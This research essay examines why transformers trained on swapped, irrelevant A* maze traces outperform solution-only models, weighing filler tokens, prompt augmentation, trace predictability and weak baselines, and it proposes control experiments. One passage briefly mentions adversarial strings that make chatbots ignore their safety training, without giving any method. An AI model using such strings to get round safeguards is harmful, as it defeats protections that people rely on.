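If foreign traces work in this way, replacing them with dots should work equally well. In *Protoreasoning in Tiny Transformers*, Valle and Reid (2026) tested dots on a different problem, where they did poorly. Their models have about a million parameters and read strings of nested brackets. In one task, the model must give the path to the most deeply nested pair, and the trace repeats the string while deleting brackets that cannot belong to the answer. On nesting depths held out at random from training, the models scored 93.6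 percent without a trace, 95.4 percent with one, and 9.8 percent when dots replaced the trace's content. Dots did worse than no trace in all 12 of the paper's comparisons, which cover two tasks and six ways of choosing the held-out problems.

Extra positions were clearly not enough there. Still, dots may be a worse filler than a foreign trace simply because a row of identical tokens gives a model that writes its own dots few cues for when to stop. An A* trace has an obvious end, because the last cell it closes is the goal, where the estimated remaining distance is zero. A model trained on swapped traces can detect that ending without any information about its own maze. A fair test on mazes would therefore supply the dots or fix their number.

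### Prompt augmentation

Stechly and colleagues offer an idea of their own, which they call speculative. They suggest treating intermediate tokens as an addition to the prompt that makes the model more likely to answer correctly. With X for the task prompt and PA for the added text, their condition is

Pr[Sol(LLM(X + PA), X)] > Pr[Sol(LLM(X), X)],

where LLM(X) is the model's output for X and Sol(y, X) means that y solves X. Training then has to find a function PA = f(X, LLM) that picks a helpful addition for each task. Nothing requires the addition to make sense to a person. As support, Stechly and colleagues point to meaningless strings that make chatbots ignore their safety training.

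As it stands, the condition requires only that the added text helps, so it excludes very little. A correct trace, an unrelated trace or a row of dots would each meet it by helping. It would fail only if the same model did equally well without the text.

The maze experiments do not test even that, because they compare a swapped model with a separately trained solution-only model, while the formula compares the same model with and without the addition. If the benefit of traces comes from training on them, the swapped model might do just as well without writing one. Su and colleagues' Dualformer suggests that this is possible, since it far outperformed a solution-only model even when it wrote no trace, although its training traces matched their mazes.

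Stechly and colleagues suggest that trace tokens may bring a problem closer to the model's training distribution. This is true in a rather trivial sense for a model trained on swapped traces, because every plan in its training data came after a trace. Without a trace, it would have to start a plan in a kind of context that was absent from its training data. This could explain why the model needs a trace at test time, but not why it does better than a model trained on bare plans, which also works in a familiar context at test time.

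If the right addition, given by f, depends on the maze, some foreign traces should work better than others for a given maze, and exchanging them should lower accuracy. If any trace works equally well, f hardly depends on X, and "prompt augmentation" only means adding filler. The adversarial strings used against chatbots are not a close parallel, because attackers choose them for their effect on the model, while the foreign traces were assigned by a random shuffle.

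### Consistent and predictable traces

Consistency in the training data cannot explain why training on unrelated traces works better than training on no traces, because a training set containing only plans is also perfectly consistent. Stechly and colleagues credit consistency based on their partly swapped data.

Alberghi, Demyanenko and colleagues (2025) make the idea more precise in *On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning*, a study of shortest paths. They trained small transformers from scratch on graphs whose nodes are arranged in up to seven layers. Each link has a weight, and the model must find the route from the first layer to the last with the lowest total weight. A trace lists partial routes with their correct total weights, and the answer repeats the best complete route found.

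The researchers varied the order in which the search extends these partial routes. An efficient search finishes one layer before it starts the next and takes 33 steps on average. A depth-first search follows one route as far as it can, often has to revise earlier results, and takes 58. A search in random order takes 43. With the same amount of training text, the model trained on depth-first traces found the optimal route most often, even though its longer traces meant it saw fewer graphs. The model trained on random-order traces did worst.

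Length alone did not produce the benefit. When Alberghi and colleagues repeated every step of the efficient search, the traces grew to about 65 steps and accuracy fell slightly. A model trained on traces with randomly repeated steps did much worse. It found the route with the lowest total weight for only 18 percent of graphs when it always wrote the most probable token, because it tended to get stuck in loops. Sampling tokens according to their probabilities helped it escape the loops and raised the figure to 81 percent.

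They attribute the pattern to how predictable the traces are. The model trained on depth-first traces assigned the highest average probability to its own next tokens, and the one trained on random-order traces assigned the lowest. In a depth-first search, each step usually continues the one before it, so the next one is easy to predict.

Swapped traces are harder to predict than correct ones, so this doesn't explain swapped models well. In the normal data, the maze determines the trace apart from ties, but in the swapped data the model has to predict a search through a maze that isn't in its input. The input doesn't show which neighbours of a closed cell are free, so even a perfect model often couldn't predict the next line with certainty. Going by predictability, normal models should learn better than swapped ones.

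A weaker version of this explanation might still hold. A swapped model may quickly learn what unrelated traces usually look like, and after that it can improve mainly on the plan. A normal model can keep lowering its error on a long and demanding trace for much of its training. This would fit the signs that swapped models learn to solve mazes sooner than normal models, but it would not explain their lead over solution-only models.

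The graph study is evidence about which correct search a transformer learns most easily. It is sometimes taken as further evidence that a trace need not be good to be useful, but its inefficient traces were still correct, concerned the right graph and contained the answer.

### Ignoring the trace

Another possible reason swapped models outperform normal models is that they ignore the trace. On an unfamiliar maze, wrong steps and malformed lines in the trace can prevent a normal model from producing a correct plan, but they cannot affect a model that has learned to work out the plan from the maze itself.

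If this account is right, swapped models should do best where normal models write bad traces, as long as the network can find the route without writing out a search. The results for models trained from scratch largely fit. The swapped models had their biggest leads on Searchformer-style and Drunkard's Walk mazes, not on Wilson mazes, where normal models more often pair a correct plan with a valid trace. Puduppully and colleagues' models could not solve longer arithmetic problems without writing steps, so the swapped model, which ignored its trace, solved almost none of them.

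The results for the pretrained Qwen3-8B fit this explanation less well. On Drunkard's Walk mazes, the version trained on swapped traces did worse than both the version trained on normal traces and the one trained on solutions alone, although its traces were as irrelevant to the mazes as the small models' were.

The account also doesn't explain why the swapped model outperforms solution-only models. A solution-only model takes its plan directly from the maze too, and has no trace to mislead it. If the account were complete, the solution-only model should have matched the swapped model.

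"Ignoring the trace" is also ambiguous. A swapped model may ignore which tokens the trace contains but still use their positions to work on the maze, or it may ignore the positions as well. When Brauer and colleagues added dots, DeepSeek V3 still used the dots' positions. In one middle layer, the share of the answer position's attention that went to the question fell from about 16 percent to between 3 and 4 percent, while 13 to 18 percent went to the dots, which themselves attended to the question. The same measurement on a swapped maze model would show whether its plan comes directly from the maze or through the trace positions.

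### A weak baseline

The 73-point gain on Wilson mazes is measured from a solution-only score of 10 percent. *Transformers Can Navigate Mazes With Multi-Step Prediction* (Nolte, Kitouni et al., 2024) gives good reason to think that such low scores come from how the models are trained rather than from a limit on what a network can do without a trace.

One study trained transformers with eight million parameters on mazes and paths, without traces. In training, the model predicts a randomly hidden share of the tokens, anywhere from none to all, from the rest, instead of always predicting the next token. It therefore has to fill in parts of a path from either side and several steps ahead. At test time it writes the path from left to right, as usual.

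On 30 by 30 depth-first mazes, this raised accuracy from 18.8 to 93.8 percent. Nolte and colleagues also trained on Lehnert and colleagues' mazes and compared the results with Lehnert and colleagues' published scores. All of the models below trained on 100,000 mazes, and a path counts only if it matches the reference path exactly. In percent:

| Model | 10 × 10 | 20 × 20 | 30 × 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
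| Hidden tokens, no trace, 8 million parameters | 98.5 | 95.2 | 85.5 |
| Next token, no trace, 175 million parameters | 94.9 | 53.5 | 19.3 |
| Next token, A* traces, 175 million parameters | 98.5 | 90.4 | 70.2 |

A model that wrote only a path beat a model with more than 20 times as many parameters that wrote out a full A* search first. Exact matching understates the smaller model's ability, because some of the paths counted as wrong were equally short alternatives.

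The comparison is imperfect because the new models trained for up to 3,000 passes over their data, compared with about four for the maze models of Stechly and colleagues, and they use a separate part of the network to read the maze. But more passes alone do not explain the result. On the depth-first mazes, Nolte and colleagues gave the next-token models the same number of passes and chose their architecture and settings with some care, but they still failed.

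A likely reason is that next-token training makes most of a path too easy to predict. The model always sees the correct path so far, so in a corridor it can predict the next cell without using the goal's location, by picking the free neighbour that the path did not just come from. Only the junctions require planning, and they make up a small part of the training signal. Hiding stretches of the path removes this shortcut.

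It is less clear how a foreign trace would help with the same problem, because the plan that follows it and the shortcut are both unchanged. But a foreign trace might teach the model skills it needs to check a possible move against the list of walls in the prompt. Each time the search closes a cell, the next lines list some of its neighbours, each with a distance to the goal. To predict these lines, the model has to look up coordinates it has already written and work out which cells are adjacent. At about 1,500 tokens per trace, one pass over 500,000 mazes gives it some 750 million tokens of practice.

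On this view, foreign traces should help a network that lacks these skills and do little for one that has them. This explanation fits the main results better than the others. Foreign traces did not help Qwen3-8B or Puduppully and colleagues' arithmetic models, which could already solve many problems after training on bare answers. The large gain appeared in small models trained from scratch, where the solution-only baseline had barely learned the task.

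There is also evidence against this explanation. Plans also consist of neighbouring cells, so 500,000 of them should be enough to teach a network which coordinates are adjacent. In the first version of the maze paper, the solution-only model did no better with 500,000 mazes than with 50,000. If it lacked practice with coordinates, ten times as many plans should have helped. Traces may give more useful practice, or the baseline may have had some other problem, such as unsuitable training settings. Stechly and colleagues list one learning rate and one weight decay for all their models trained from scratch, and do not report tuning either separately for solution-only training.

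### Why mazes and arithmetic may differ

Many researchers would say, more simply, that a trace stores results for later steps. This is plainly part of what it does in arithmetic. In *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025) fine-tuned a model with 1.5 billion parameters to multiply long numbers and to find the largest sum along a path through a grid of numbers. Without written steps, the model began to fail at three-digit multiplication. It was nearly perfect with them, and it did as well when the steps contained only numbers and symbols.

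They then changed single numbers in the trace at test time. When the model was multiplying 8493 by 7, they changed a carried digit from 2 to 4, and the model wrote 59471 instead of 59451, as expected if it was using the altered digit. Most of the failures in multiplication were shortcuts, where the model did not need the stored number. For example, when it multiplied 7967 by 1000, it copied 7967 regardless of the changed carry.

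*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) compares a language model to a person at a whiteboard who loses all memory every ten seconds and can add one word each time. Whatever the person needs later has to be on the board, but the notes may mean something different to them than to other readers. For example, a program that calculates the sequence 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42 could write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52 if it subtracted 10 from each number before using it.

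Levy and colleagues cite the maze experiments as a case where accurate answers follow irrelevant text. A private code cannot explain this case, because a trace that stored anything about the maze, in any code, would have to vary with the maze, and training on swapped traces pushes a model to write traces that do not. Before GRPO, the model therefore cannot store results about the maze in its trace tokens, but it can still store them in the hidden states at those positions, as happened with the dots that Brauer and colleagues studied.

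The different outcomes for mazes and arithmetic may depend on whether a network can solve the problem without storing results as text. It evidently can for mazes of this size, since the models of Nolte and colleagues did so. A maze also allows a search with few dependent steps. Once a network has computed which pairs of cells lie within one move of each other, it can use this to find the pairs within two moves, then four, then eight. Ten doublings cover 1,024 moves, more than the number of cells in the grid. Each doubling handles all the pairs at once, so the method needs little depth but a lot of room, which extra positions provide. It is unknown whether the models trained on swapped traces do anything like this, because Stechly and colleagues did not examine their internals.

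The school arithmetic problems offer no equally simple shortcut. A step may multiply two earlier results, each of which depends on others, and the network needs both values to continue. A correct trace contains these values, while a foreign trace contains those of another problem and so adds no depth to the computation. This predicts what Puduppully and colleagues found, which is that on problems with 15 operations the model needed correct traces and foreign ones did not help. It does not explain why training on foreign traces worked worse than training on none. The most likely reason is that learning to write them used up training that the model needed for the answers.

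A maze with no costs may be an unusually favourable case for a model that writes nothing useful. The grid layout does not explain why mazes are easier. The grid task of Zhu and colleagues also concerns a route, but direct answers failed as the grids grew because the model had to compute and compare many sums. In the graph study, which also involves costs, the models without traces failed on the larger graphs.

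### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Four controls on a swapped maze model would do much to separate extra computation from better training:

| Control | If extra positions cause the gain | If training on trace text causes the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Train with fillers as long as the foreign traces | The gain remains | The gain disappears |
| Train with foreign traces in the context, but do not train the model to predict them | The gain remains | The gain disappears |
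| Replace the trace with a much shorter one at test time | Accuracy falls | Accuracy holds, if the model can cope with the unfamiliar context |
| Probe the hidden states at the trace positions | They contain parts of the route, and the plan depends on them | The plan does not depend on them |

Stechly et al. report none of these tests for their maze models, but other groups have run versions of three of them on other tasks. Pfau et al. and Valle and Reid trained models with fillers and got opposite results. Sullivan and Koller replaced whole traces in pretrained language models at test time, and Zhu et al. replaced single numbers. Brauer et al. read the hidden states at filler positions and exchanged them between problems, which is the most direct test of the four.

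The second control seems to be the rarest. Alberghi and colleagues come close, training their models to predict the trace but not the graph in the prompt. Running the control on mazes would require little more than changing the training loss. Researchers would have to supply a foreign trace at test time, because the model would never have learned to write one.

A fifth test would separate the two causes in time. A model could first train on A* traces alone, without mazes or plans, and then on mazes and their plans, without traces. If it came close to the swapped model's 83 percent without writing a trace, extra positions could not be the reason.

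One way to test whether the extra positions help requires no new training. When a model trained on swapped traces samples several traces for the same maze, some will be much longer than others by chance. If the extra positions help, the plans that follow the longer traces should be correct more often.
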